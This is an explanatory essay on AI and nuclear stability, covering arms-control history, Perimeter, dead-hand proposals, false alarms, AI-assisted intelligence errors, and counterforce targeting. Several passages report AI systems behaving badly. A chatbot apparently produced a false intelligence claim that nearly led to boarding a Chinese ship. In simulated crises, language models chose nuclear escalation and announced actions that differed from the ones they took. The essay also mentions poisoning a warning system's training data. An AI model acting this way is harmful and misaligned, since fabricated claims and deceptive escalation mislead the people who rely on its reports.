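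Johnson proposed a freeze on both offensive and defensive weapons in December 1966, after the Soviet Union began building a defence around Moscow. The Soviets were still behind in missile numbers and would not negotiate. Johnson then approved a thin American system, which Nixon turned into Safeguard, a project meant primarily to protect missile silos. Nine days before Nixon announced Safeguard, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard said there was "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead", according to *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting* (1969). That August, a proposal to prohibit the system failed in the Senate by one vote.

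By then both governments had reasons to stop. The Soviet leadership wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences. Leonid Brezhnev relied heavily on the scientist Mstislav Keldysh for advice on nuclear strategy, and Burr and Savranskaya note that Keldysh opposed large spending on such defences. An attacker with MIRVs could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. Kissinger's scientific advisers called a complete ban "the least costly, the least complex, the most stable" of the choices they had compared.

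A complete ban on missile defences was probably within reach. Kieninger describes how Soviet negotiators quickly accepted an American proposal in April 1970 to let each side defend only its capital. In July 1971 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, asked about banning defences altogether. Kissinger would not sign a separate deal on defences because he would have lost a way to press Moscow on offensive missiles, and Nixon blocked the total ban. The White House also worried that MIRVs would be harder to justify without Soviet defences to overcome.

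The treaty that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972 allowed each country two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, while the United States shut down its only site, in North Dakota, within months of completing it.

The two rivals therefore limited a weapon from which neither expected much, but not the one in which Washington thought it had a lead. Smith had warned in 1969 that if an agreement left some weapons out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Even so, the treaty prevented a race in defences between the two countries for thirty years.

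Each country monitored the other's compliance without inspectors, using its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which the treaty called "national technical means". Both promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide what they were building, and a joint commission dealt with complaints. Monitoring worked because a nationwide defence needs very large radars, which take years to build and are easy to photograph. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help to guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found one deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, well before it was finished. The Soviet government denied breaking the treaty for six years, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

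President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Bush argued that it dated from a different era and prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, such as North Korea. The US government then regarded Russia as weak and fairly friendly, so competition with Russia was not the main motive. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security.

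Russia later developed a manoeuvring glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Putin openly described them as ways to get past American missile defences (O'Brien 2019, *Whither Skynet?*).

### Perimeter

If an American strike killed Soviet leaders or cut their communications, nobody might be left to order retaliation. More missiles could not solve this problem. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) collects interviews with Soviet officials for the Pentagon. In one, the missile designer Viktor Surikov said that knowledgeable leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively. Instead, they could attack first if war seemed certain, or launch on warning of an American attack.

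Korobushin described how little time the second option allowed. Satellites would detect American missiles about 30 minutes before they landed, but Soviet commanders did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. That left a little over ten minutes to decide.

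Perimeter offered a way to retaliate later. The American analyst Bruce Blair revealed it to the Western public in a newspaper article. As Blair (1993) explains in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the Soviet general staff would switch the system on in a crisis by sending part of the launch codes to a special radio station. If the station lost contact with the general staff and its sensors detected nuclear explosions nearby, its equipment would assemble a launch order. A buried antenna would send the order to rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These rockets would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order to fire, and the missiles would launch without any action by their crews. In a test on 13 November 1984, one such rocket triggered the launch of a long-range missile in Kazakhstan.

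Accounts differ on what the people in the radio station were supposed to do. In Blair's account, a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and machines did everything else. In the book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, a junior officer in a bunker decides whether to launch. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, also said that a few duty officers might have to decide.

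Accounts conflict more sharply over whether the Soviet Union ever installed a fully automatic trigger. Surikov claimed to have designed one, with sensors for light, radiation and ground shock. Two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Korobushin told the same researchers that such a system existed, needed nobody to press a button, and was switched on only in a crisis. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored automatic triggers but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable.

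These men were speaking from memory about a secret system, and some may have confused the launch rockets, which certainly existed, with the trigger, which may not have. But if Surikov and Danilevich are right, the Soviet military rejected the most automated version as too dangerous, without any agreement or sign of American restraint.

Perimeter arguably made the world safer because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow in any case need not decide within the ten minutes, and can wait to see whether a warning is false. Lowther and McGiffin, who want a similar system for the United States, make this argument in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). The argument is reasonable, but there is little sign that the Soviets became more willing to wait. Korobushin, who was responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said that they were preparing only to launch while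 an attack was under way. Perimeter could also have created a new risk by mistaking an accident or a conventional explosion for the start of a nuclear war.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which greatly reduced its value as a deterrent. Yarynich called this utter stupidity, since the system could discourage an attack on the leadership only if the Americans knew about it. A 1980 presidential directive had shaped American plans for selective nuclear strikes, and press reports suggested that Soviet leaders might be early targets. Korobushin believed that Perimeter made such a plan futile, but American planners could not take account of a system they did not know about. An American president might have ordered a strike on Moscow, hoping to paralyse Soviet forces, and instead set off a massive retaliation.

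The United States also feared losing its leaders, but it relied more on people. It gave some commanders advance authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with Washington and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair thought in 1993 that these arrangements were probably still in force. Reiner and Wehsener (2019) note in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* that the United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but never connected them to an equivalent of the Soviet dead hand because it feared accidents.

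### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin first called for an American system in August 2019, in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argue that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, may leave the president six minutes or less to decide. They consider three answers that do not need AI. The United States could make its forces better able to survive an attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place its own fast missiles near its rivals until they agreed to negotiate.

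Their fourth option is an AI system that the president would instruct in advance. It would detect an attack, choose the response that best matched those instructions and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons without waiting for the leadership to stop responding. They also admit AI's numerous failures, and write that their main concern is shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the government picks.

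O'Brien replied that the new weapons had changed much less than Lowther and McGiffin claimed. On a long flight, a Russian glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives more warning. Submarines had been able to threaten Washington with cruise missiles for decades. O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with a crisis in which opponents plant false information and destroy the sensors that supply its data. The Go program that Lowther and McGiffin had cited plays the board game at a superhuman level, but it always receives the correct position of every piece. Mobile command posts, or an aircraft that could keep the president in the air for longer, would provide more time at less risk.

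O'Brien did not oppose AI in intelligence work. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship loading at a nuclear storage site and unloading in Cuba, but did not connect them until after the missile crisis. Software that connected such reports in time could be very useful.

Shanahan, then the general in charge of the Pentagon's AI centre, was just as clear about launch decisions. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) reports him saying that nobody was keener on military AI than he was, but that "there is one area where I pause", namely nuclear command and control.

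Reiner and Wehsener thought that the dispute over a dead hand was distracting people from more likely uses. From public sources they identified 99 of the systems that make up American NC3, and after interviewing experts they judged that about 39 per cent could plausibly use deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. If the same share held for all 240 systems in the highest estimate, more than 90 could use it. None of the designers they spoke to said they planned to use it. Reiner and Wehsener worried that small errors in many connected systems might add up in ways that nobody had tested.

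Lowther answered the critics in October 2019, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. Lowther argued that people also make mistakes under stress, and that layers of checks could protect against a machine's errors as they already do against human ones. Lowther also made an unusually direct version of the competition argument, predicting that competition with Russia and China might force the United States to adopt technologies that its leaders then ruled out, because "fear and self-interest trump morality".

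The more detailed 2024 version of the proposal gives the system two modes. In manual mode, it would speed up warning and remind the president of choices made earlier in calm discussions with advisers. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis after telling the opponent, the system would authorise the response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before passing on an assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed. The public announcement would avoid the Soviet mistake over secrecy. The voting is less reassuring, because algorithms of different designs can all be wrong if the same sensors feed them the same misleading data. Voting also cannot make up for the lack of data from real nuclear wars, a problem Scharre raises in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025).

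### Why restraint sometimes won, and how AI differs

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences when neither expected to gain much from a race. Nixon and Kissinger refused to give up MIRVs because they expected the American lead to last. They were proved wrong within about two years of the treaty. This suggests that the payoffs in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma are often leaders' guesses, and that a government may reject restraint because it has overestimated its advantage.

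Each side's ability to observe the other's weapons programs also mattered. Each could watch the other build large radars but could observe MIRVs only in flight tests. A report by the congressional Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments devoted a section to the "point of no return" on MIRVs. Once the United States had finished testing in 1970, a test ban would have kept the Soviet Union behind, so Moscow had no reason to accept one.

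The decisions about automatic launch did not depend on seeing what the rival was doing. American officials kept their launch rockets separate from an automatic trigger because they feared an accident, and by Danilevich's account the Soviets stopped developing automatic triggers for a similar reason. Commanders in both countries had the authority to say no, whereas Smith could only advise a president who had already decided. These decisions support the view that nuclear commands have their own reasons for caution about AI, at least where a mistake could launch their own weapons.

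AI is harder to limit by treaty than radars or MIRVs. Engineers can use an ordinary building to train and test a system that recognises missile launches, copy it to every command post in a day and change it the following week. There may be no flight test for a rival to observe, and no obvious point after which a ban would come too late. Image-recognition methods also have many civilian uses, so governments could hardly prohibit them and would have to restrict what armed forces do with them.

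Intelligence agencies will also have less evidence to work with. Helms and the White House disagreed about SS-9 tests that American instruments had recorded, and later events showed who was right. An agency judging whether China's warning software is ahead of America's may have only speeches, purchase records and a few leaks. Exaggerated claims about a rival's lead would be easier to make and harder to disprove.

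AI is easier to give up than MIRVs in one respect. Moscow and Washington would have had to rebuild or retire missiles to reverse their decision to deploy MIRVs, but a command that loses confidence in a piece of software may be able to switch it off, provided it has kept the older equipment and people who know how to use it.

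## How AI errors in warning and intelligence could reach a launch decision

An AI error could contribute to a mistaken nuclear launch in two main ways. Faulty software could report a missile attack that isn't happening, or appear to confirm a false report, and the warning might reach the president within minutes. Over days or weeks, software could also add false claims to intelligence reports and lead a government to expect an attack that nobody is planning. These errors can compound, because leaders who already expect an attack are more likely to believe a false warning.

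### From the sensor to the president

Suppose an infrared satellite detects a bright, moving spot over an opponent's missile field. A trained system classifies the spot as a missile, a space rocket, a fire or sunlight on a cloud, and gives a confidence score of, say, 97 per cent. The score reflects how well the signal fits the system's training examples, but a person in a hurry could easily mistake it for the probability that an attack is under way.

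Other software then combines the satellite's detection with radar data and estimates where the object will land. If the software matches the detection to the wrong radar track, perhaps that of a passing satellite, one doubtful signal will look like an attack that two instruments have confirmed.

Warning staff also want to know what the opponent has been doing lately. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, could summarise the week's intelligence for them. The summary might leave out that a claim came from a single unreliable source, or include a claim that appears in no source, which engineers call a hallucination.

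In an emergency conference, the president hears how many missiles there are, where they seem to be heading, how many minutes remain and what the options are. The participants may not know which of these statements depend on AI, and the president has no time to examine the original data.

An error is most likely to get through when a step in the process discards the details that would have exposed it. American commanders confirm a warning by voice with the sensor sites, which helps because the crews there can check it against their instruments. This helps much less if the crews are reading the output of the same software that produced the warning.

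### Why most alarms are false

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent sensor will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of an attack being under way at any given check is one in a million. The sensor detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, and when there is no attack it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. In a billion checks, it would detect 999 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

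| Warning system | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 999 | 100,000 | about 1% |
| One sensor with ten times fewer false alarms | 999 | 10,000 | about 9% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 998 | 10 | about 99% |
| Two sensors that share a model | 998 | 50,000 | about 2% |

Even if the sensor were ten times better at avoiding false alarms, more than nine alarms in ten would still be false. Adding a second, independent sensor helps far more. Both sensors would raise a false alarm together in only one of every 100 million checks (1/10,000 × 1/10,000), so when they agree, the attack is almost certainly real. This is why the American warning process relies on two different kinds of instrument.

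In the last row, both sensors pass their data through the same trained model. The second sensor now repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms, so the two are wrong together once in 20,000 checks. This makes the second sensor nearly worthless, although nothing is wrong with the instrument itself. Even if it repeats only one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms, the chance that a double alarm is real drops from 99 per cent to about 50 per cent.

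Such sharing could be hard to notice. Two contractors might build separate models but train them on the same simulated attacks or start from the same commercial image-recognition system. The models would have different names and code but could still make many of the same mistakes.

Intelligence affects the calculation through the starting estimate, which is one in a million in this example. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false-alarm rate. An alarm from one sensor multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.0001, or 9,990, which raises them from one in a million to only about one in 100.

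Now suppose that leaders conclude from intelligence reports that the opponent is preparing to attack, and put the chance at one in a thousand. They would then calculate that an alarm from a single sensor was about 91 per cent likely to be real. If the reports were wrong and the chance was still one in a million, the correct figure would be 1 per cent. A false intelligence report can therefore make a false alarm look convincing even when the sensors are working as designed.

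Governments keep the real error rates secret. In practice, crews assessing a warning also consider how many missiles there seem to be, where they came from and whether the two countries are in a crisis. Such details have exposed false alarms in the past.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which warned of missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers contacted the satellite and radar sites and learned that none had detected any missiles.

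On 3 June 1980, American command posts received warnings of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The number of missiles reported kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensor sites detected none. A faulty computer chip in a communications device had been putting wrong numbers into the messages, and it caused another false alarm three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm before he could be sure. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. Ground radar, which should have picked up real missiles a few minutes later,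 found none.

In the two American cases, the sensors worked but the computers between them and the commanders failed, so checking the sensor data directly exposed the error. In the Soviet case, the satellites themselves were wrong. Petrov needed data from a different kind of instrument to be certain, and until he had it, he relied on his understanding of how a war might start. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an analysis for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a real threat.

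AI could also hide clues like the changing numbers in the 1980 false alarm, which looked wrong to the people who saw them. A program that turned the inconsistent data into one clear, plausible summary might have removed the best reason for doubt. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles, however, was partly a guess. A real attack could begin that way, and the same reasoning would not have exposed a false alarm that showed 500 missiles.

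### Automation bias, scarce data and manipulated inputs

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It can lead people to act on a false warning, or to overlook a real danger because no alarm has sounded. Petrov is famous partly because he resisted this bias.

A naval accident shows how people can trust their equipment too much even without AI. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea and fired at another. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a data network that helped the ship track aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and both jets were later labeled "unknown". Some of the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators cited "expectation and false belief" that the network and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft were working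 properly.

Improving the software can make automation bias worse. An operator whose system has correctly identified every space launch and forest fire for ten years has good reason to trust it in ordinary conditions. But that record is little evidence of how it would perform in a nuclear crisis, when the inputs would look different and a mistake would matter most.

This is partly a problem of data. To be 95 per cent sure that a system raises a false alarm less than once in 10,000 checks, engineers would need about 30,000 representative checks without a false alarm, which they can collect in peacetime. To be equally sure that the system detects at least 99.9 per cent of attacks, they would need to see it detect about 3,000 nuclear missile attacks in a row, and no such attack has ever happened. They can use test launches, missiles fired in conventional wars and simulated attacks instead. But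 a simulation includes only what its designers thought of, and the designers of the Soviet satellites had not prepared them for sunlight at that angle.

An opponent can also manipulate the data a system receives. It could use decoys or false radio signals to make harmless objects look like missiles, or real missiles look harmless. It could tamper with the training data years in advance so that the system ignores a certain pattern. A third country or a terrorist group might try to convince two nuclear-armed rivals that they were under attack from each other.

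Fear of manipulation can also do harm, because leaders may stop believing accurate warnings. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said AI had sped up intelligence work enough to allow once-impossible missions. Defense One (2026) reports that he also warned hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. A president who distrusted all digital information would be harder to fool with a false alarm, but also harder to convince that an alarm was false.

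### The report about a Chinese ship

In 2026 a false claim from an AI chatbot reportedly came close to causing an armed confrontation between the United States and China. The claim led to preparations for a conventional operation, and the episode did not involve nuclear forces or their warning systems. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

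In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, explains that the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). It wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. With further help from AI, the analyst wrote this up in the usual format for intelligence reports, and other parts of the military received it.

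The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

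CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so its statement that the report was false depends on its sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, so there was no official account of how close the military came to boarding the ship or why officials decided to look again. The remark about nearly starting a war is one person's judgement, and China might have responded to a boarding only with protests.

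The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before. Three senior Democratic senators asked inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. In their letter, the senators said they were particularly concerned about intelligence that might lead to "a kinetic action against a nuclear-armed adversary", meaning the use of force. But IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish what had happened.

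If CNN's account is right, the second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. People tend to be wary of an answer in a chat window, but when a report is in the usual format, readers may assume that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. They had no obvious sign that this report was different. Officials found the mistake much as the officers of 1979 did, by checking the underlying information. But they were dealing with a cargo ship, which takes days to cross an ocean, and would have had only minutes to check in a missile alert.

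The senators also asked about an American strike in Minab, Iran, on 28 February. It hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Agahi. The senators cited public reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated geographical data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military had missed a note identifying one target as a school.

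Shanahan, the retired general, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to check its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. If he is right, the military is bringing AI into a field that has lost many of the people who could catch its mistakes.

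### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model might also influence leaders through its advice. Researchers can't test this in a real nuclear crisis, but they can have language models play leaders in a simulated one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

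The models led two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose its real one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through conventional attacks and limited nuclear strikes to all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear actions also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made them more severe than the model had chosen.

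In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear action, including threats and alerts, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately in one case. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both choices into all-out war. Claude often threatened a strategic attack but never carried one out.

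Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In open-ended games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. This matters especially for nuclear warning, because a missile alert leaves only minutes to decide. A model that seems cautious in tests without a deadline might give much more aggressive advice when time is short. Payne notes, however, that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

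The rate of nuclear use is weaker evidence. A model that took milder action than its opponent lost territory, and territory decided who won, so the rules rewarded escalation. Some instructions also encouraged risk, for example by telling a leader that the opportunity might not come again. Payne did not have people play the same games, so we cannot tell whether they would have been more careful. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. Developers have since replaced all three models tested.

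Earlier experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Payne mentions two from 2024. In one, several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In the other, models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

Payne says that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and is more concerned about their use in analysis and advice. The simulations give that concern limited support. They show that the choice of model and the way someone describes a crisis can change the recommendation a great deal, but they do not show how much the recommendation would sway a president or a general.

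### The case that AI makes warning safer

Nuclear warning systems without modern AI have already given false alarms of an attack because of a training exercise, a broken chip and sunlight. Supporters of AI can therefore argue that it only has to do better than the existing equipment and its hurried human operators. Agahi describes several ways AI might do better.

AI could reject more false alarms at the start of the warning process. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Another system could compare the infrared signal of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. In 1983, this comparison might have shown that the bright spots did not brighten and move as a rising missile would.

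AI could also monitor the warning equipment. Software that looks for unusual patterns in sensor readings could alert operators that an alarm probably comes from a fault, as one did in 1980. AI could combine more information than people can read in a crisis. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would bring together data from satellites, radar and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss.

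In the two-sensor calculation, if AI made one sensor ten times less likely to raise a false alarm and the two stayed independent, they would agree on a false attack about once in a billion checks instead of ten times. The chance that a double alarm was real would rise from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Operators would also have fewer single alarms to investigate and could give each one more attention.

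Better detection can also make a government less nervous. If leaders are confident that their sensors would see a real attack, they can take the absence of a warning as evidence that none is under way, and they have less reason to act on rumours. Faster processing could also give them more time. On the lowest estimates, an American president may have two or three minutes to decide. Software that confirmed a warning two minutes sooner could nearly double that time, and software that quickly exposed a false alarm could keep it from reaching the president.

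Rejecting false alarms trades off against detecting real attacks. A filter might remove 90 per cent of a sensor's false alarms but also reject 1 per cent of the real attacks it detects. A sensor that previously missed one attack in 1,000 would then miss about 11. A country with a secure second-strike capability could reasonably accept this, because it could still retaliate after a missed warning but could not undo a launch caused by a false one. The choice would be harder for a country that depended on launching its missiles before they were destroyed.

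These arguments are good reasons to develop AI for warning, but some of the benefits may be possible without it. Ordinary engineering can keep exercise data out of live systems and detect corrupted messages. The 1983 alarm is a better example of a problem that AI might solve, since trained systems are good at classifying unclear images. But a system whose training examples did not include sunlight at that angle could have made the same mistake.

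The benefit of the extra time is also uncertain. Commanders might use it to check the warning or to prepare more launch options. An opponent could also eliminate the gain by fielding faster missiles or firing from closer range.

In 2024, Scharre and Depp wrote that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered opportunities as well as risks, and they called for nuclear-armed states to commit to human control. In June 2026 they reported modest progress, because China had since joined the United States in supporting human control over the use of nuclear weapons. They called this "a valuable first step" and said much work remained. Their update covers what governments have done since 2024 and does not reverse their earlier view that AI could help or harm.

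Much of the disagreement is about whether the rest of the warning system could catch AI's mistakes. An AI check on satellite data could make a mistaken launch less likely if radar crews still worked from their own instruments and could overrule it. The same software could make a mistaken launch more likely if it also processed the radar data and wrote the summary for the president. Governments do not publish how often the parts of their warning systems fail together, so outsiders cannot tell which effect would be larger in any particular country.

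## How AI could threaten the survival of nuclear forces

AI that works as intended could also make nuclear war more likely. Suppose State A's software becomes good at finding State B's missile launchers and submarines. Whatever A intends, B will see that A might destroy B's nuclear weapons before B can use them. Advantage and stability conflict most sharply here because B fears the same capability that gives A its advantage.

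Keeping a human in the loop does not protect nuclear forces from a disarming strike that AI has made possible, because a president could personally authorise every launch in that strike. Much of the software would also belong to intelligence agencies and conventional forces, which make no nuclear launch decisions.

### How many weapons would survive

Suppose A attacks B's *N* mobile launchers and destroys each one with probability *q*. On average, *N*(1 − *q*) launchers survive. Here *q* is the chance that A locates a launcher multiplied by the chance that A then hits it.

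In an invented example, A locates 30 of B's 100 launchers and hits 90 per cent of those, so *q* is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27, and 73 launchers survive. If better software lets A locate 90 of the 100, *q* rises to 0.81 and only 19 survive, although A's missiles are no more accurate.

Nineteen nuclear weapons could still kill millions of people, and destroying every launcher is much harder than destroying most of them. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − *q*<sup>*N*</sup>. Even if B has only 20 launchers and *q* is 0.81, that chance is about 98.5 per cent.

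That figure assumes that the losses are independent. They would not be independent if the launchers shared a weakness. For example, all 20 might use a type of radio that A has secretly learned to locate. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that A has found such a weakness and can destroy every launcher. If it has not, it destroys each one with a probability of about 0.76. On average, just under four launchers still survive, but the chance that B loses all of them rises from 1.5 per cent to about 20 per cent.

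A's mistakes can be shared too. If one kind of decoy fools all of A's image-recognition software, most of the launchers may survive.

A 1.5 per cent chance of complete success should deter A, but it may not reassure B. B's leaders do not know *q*, because A keeps its software secret. They must also consider that a reckless or badly advised leader of A might attack anyway, and that any surviving launchers would still need to receive an order and their missiles would need to get past A's defences. Such fears have had some basis in the past. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a secret American study from 1983 which found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos.

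### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks, which they can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. To destroy one of these trucks, an attacker must spot and recognise it, then land a warhead nearby before the truck drives away.

The area the attacker has to cover grows with the square of the delay between a satellite seeing a truck and a warhead arriving. After an hour, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need about 180 warheads to cover that area. If the attacker could cut the delay to 15 minutes, it would need about 11.

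AI can shorten the delay that comes from people studying images. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued on the podcast 80,000 Hours that the task suits AI well, since the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can review. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which supplies pictures for training the software. A program could combine a blurry radar image, an intercepted radio signal and a road map to rule out most of the places where a truck might be.

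Radar satellites are especially useful because they work at night and through cloud. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028, according to Pimpale's AI Frontiers article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*.

Software cannot remove the missile's flight time, which is about ten minutes even for a submarine-launched missile on a low, fast path over 2,000 kilometres. B also has cheap ways to respond that don't require it to match A's AI. If its trucks drive twice as fast, A has four times as much area to cover. B can also hang nets over long stretches of road, build decoy trucks and, in a war, attack A's satellites.

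In peacetime, A may not need to track the trucks. Pimpale notes that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations. A surprise attack could catch them there. But a government is most likely to consider a first strike during a serious crisis, when its opponent would probably have sent the launchers out and better tracking would matter most.

### Detecting submarines

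Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly listen for them. Modern submarines are very quiet, while commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier. Nuclear-powered submarines have sometimes collided underwater because neither crew detected the other.

AI could help find submarines by picking out faint engine sounds from background noise. It could also combine sonar data with readings from magnetic sensors, which respond to a submarine's steel hull, and from satellite radar, which might show the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Underwater drones could follow a submarine once another sensor had found it.

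Researchers disagree about how much of this would work. In the AI Frontiers article, Pimpale suggests that radar satellites could detect submarines' wakes in certain conditions, and that satellites with lasers could find even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, however, Sanchez (2026) examines quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, can improve detection. Sanchez considers even these gains incremental, and a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

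Better listening may not be enough to find submarines across an ocean. If each sensor could hear a submarine 10 kilometres away, covering 50 million square kilometres would take about 160,000 sensors. If AI doubled that range, which would be a remarkable improvement, it would still take about 40,000. The sensors would also have to keep working for years, send back their data and survive sabotage.

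Geography makes some submarines easier to find than others. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Chinese missile submarines tend to stay near home, and about 2,800 sensors, each with a range of 20 kilometres, could cover the whole South China Sea. But China could look for and remove the sensors, and it is building up its own network of seabed sensors, underwater drones and surveillance ships.

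The technology can also protect submarines. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that a navy can use better sensors and underwater drones to detect whatever is hunting its submarines. The navy can also play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker to create false targets.

A disarming strike could fail if it missed even one submarine. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. A leader considering an attack would therefore need to locate every submarine at sea at the same time. No navy can rehearse such an attack on a rival's whole fleet without risking war.

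### Attacking command networks

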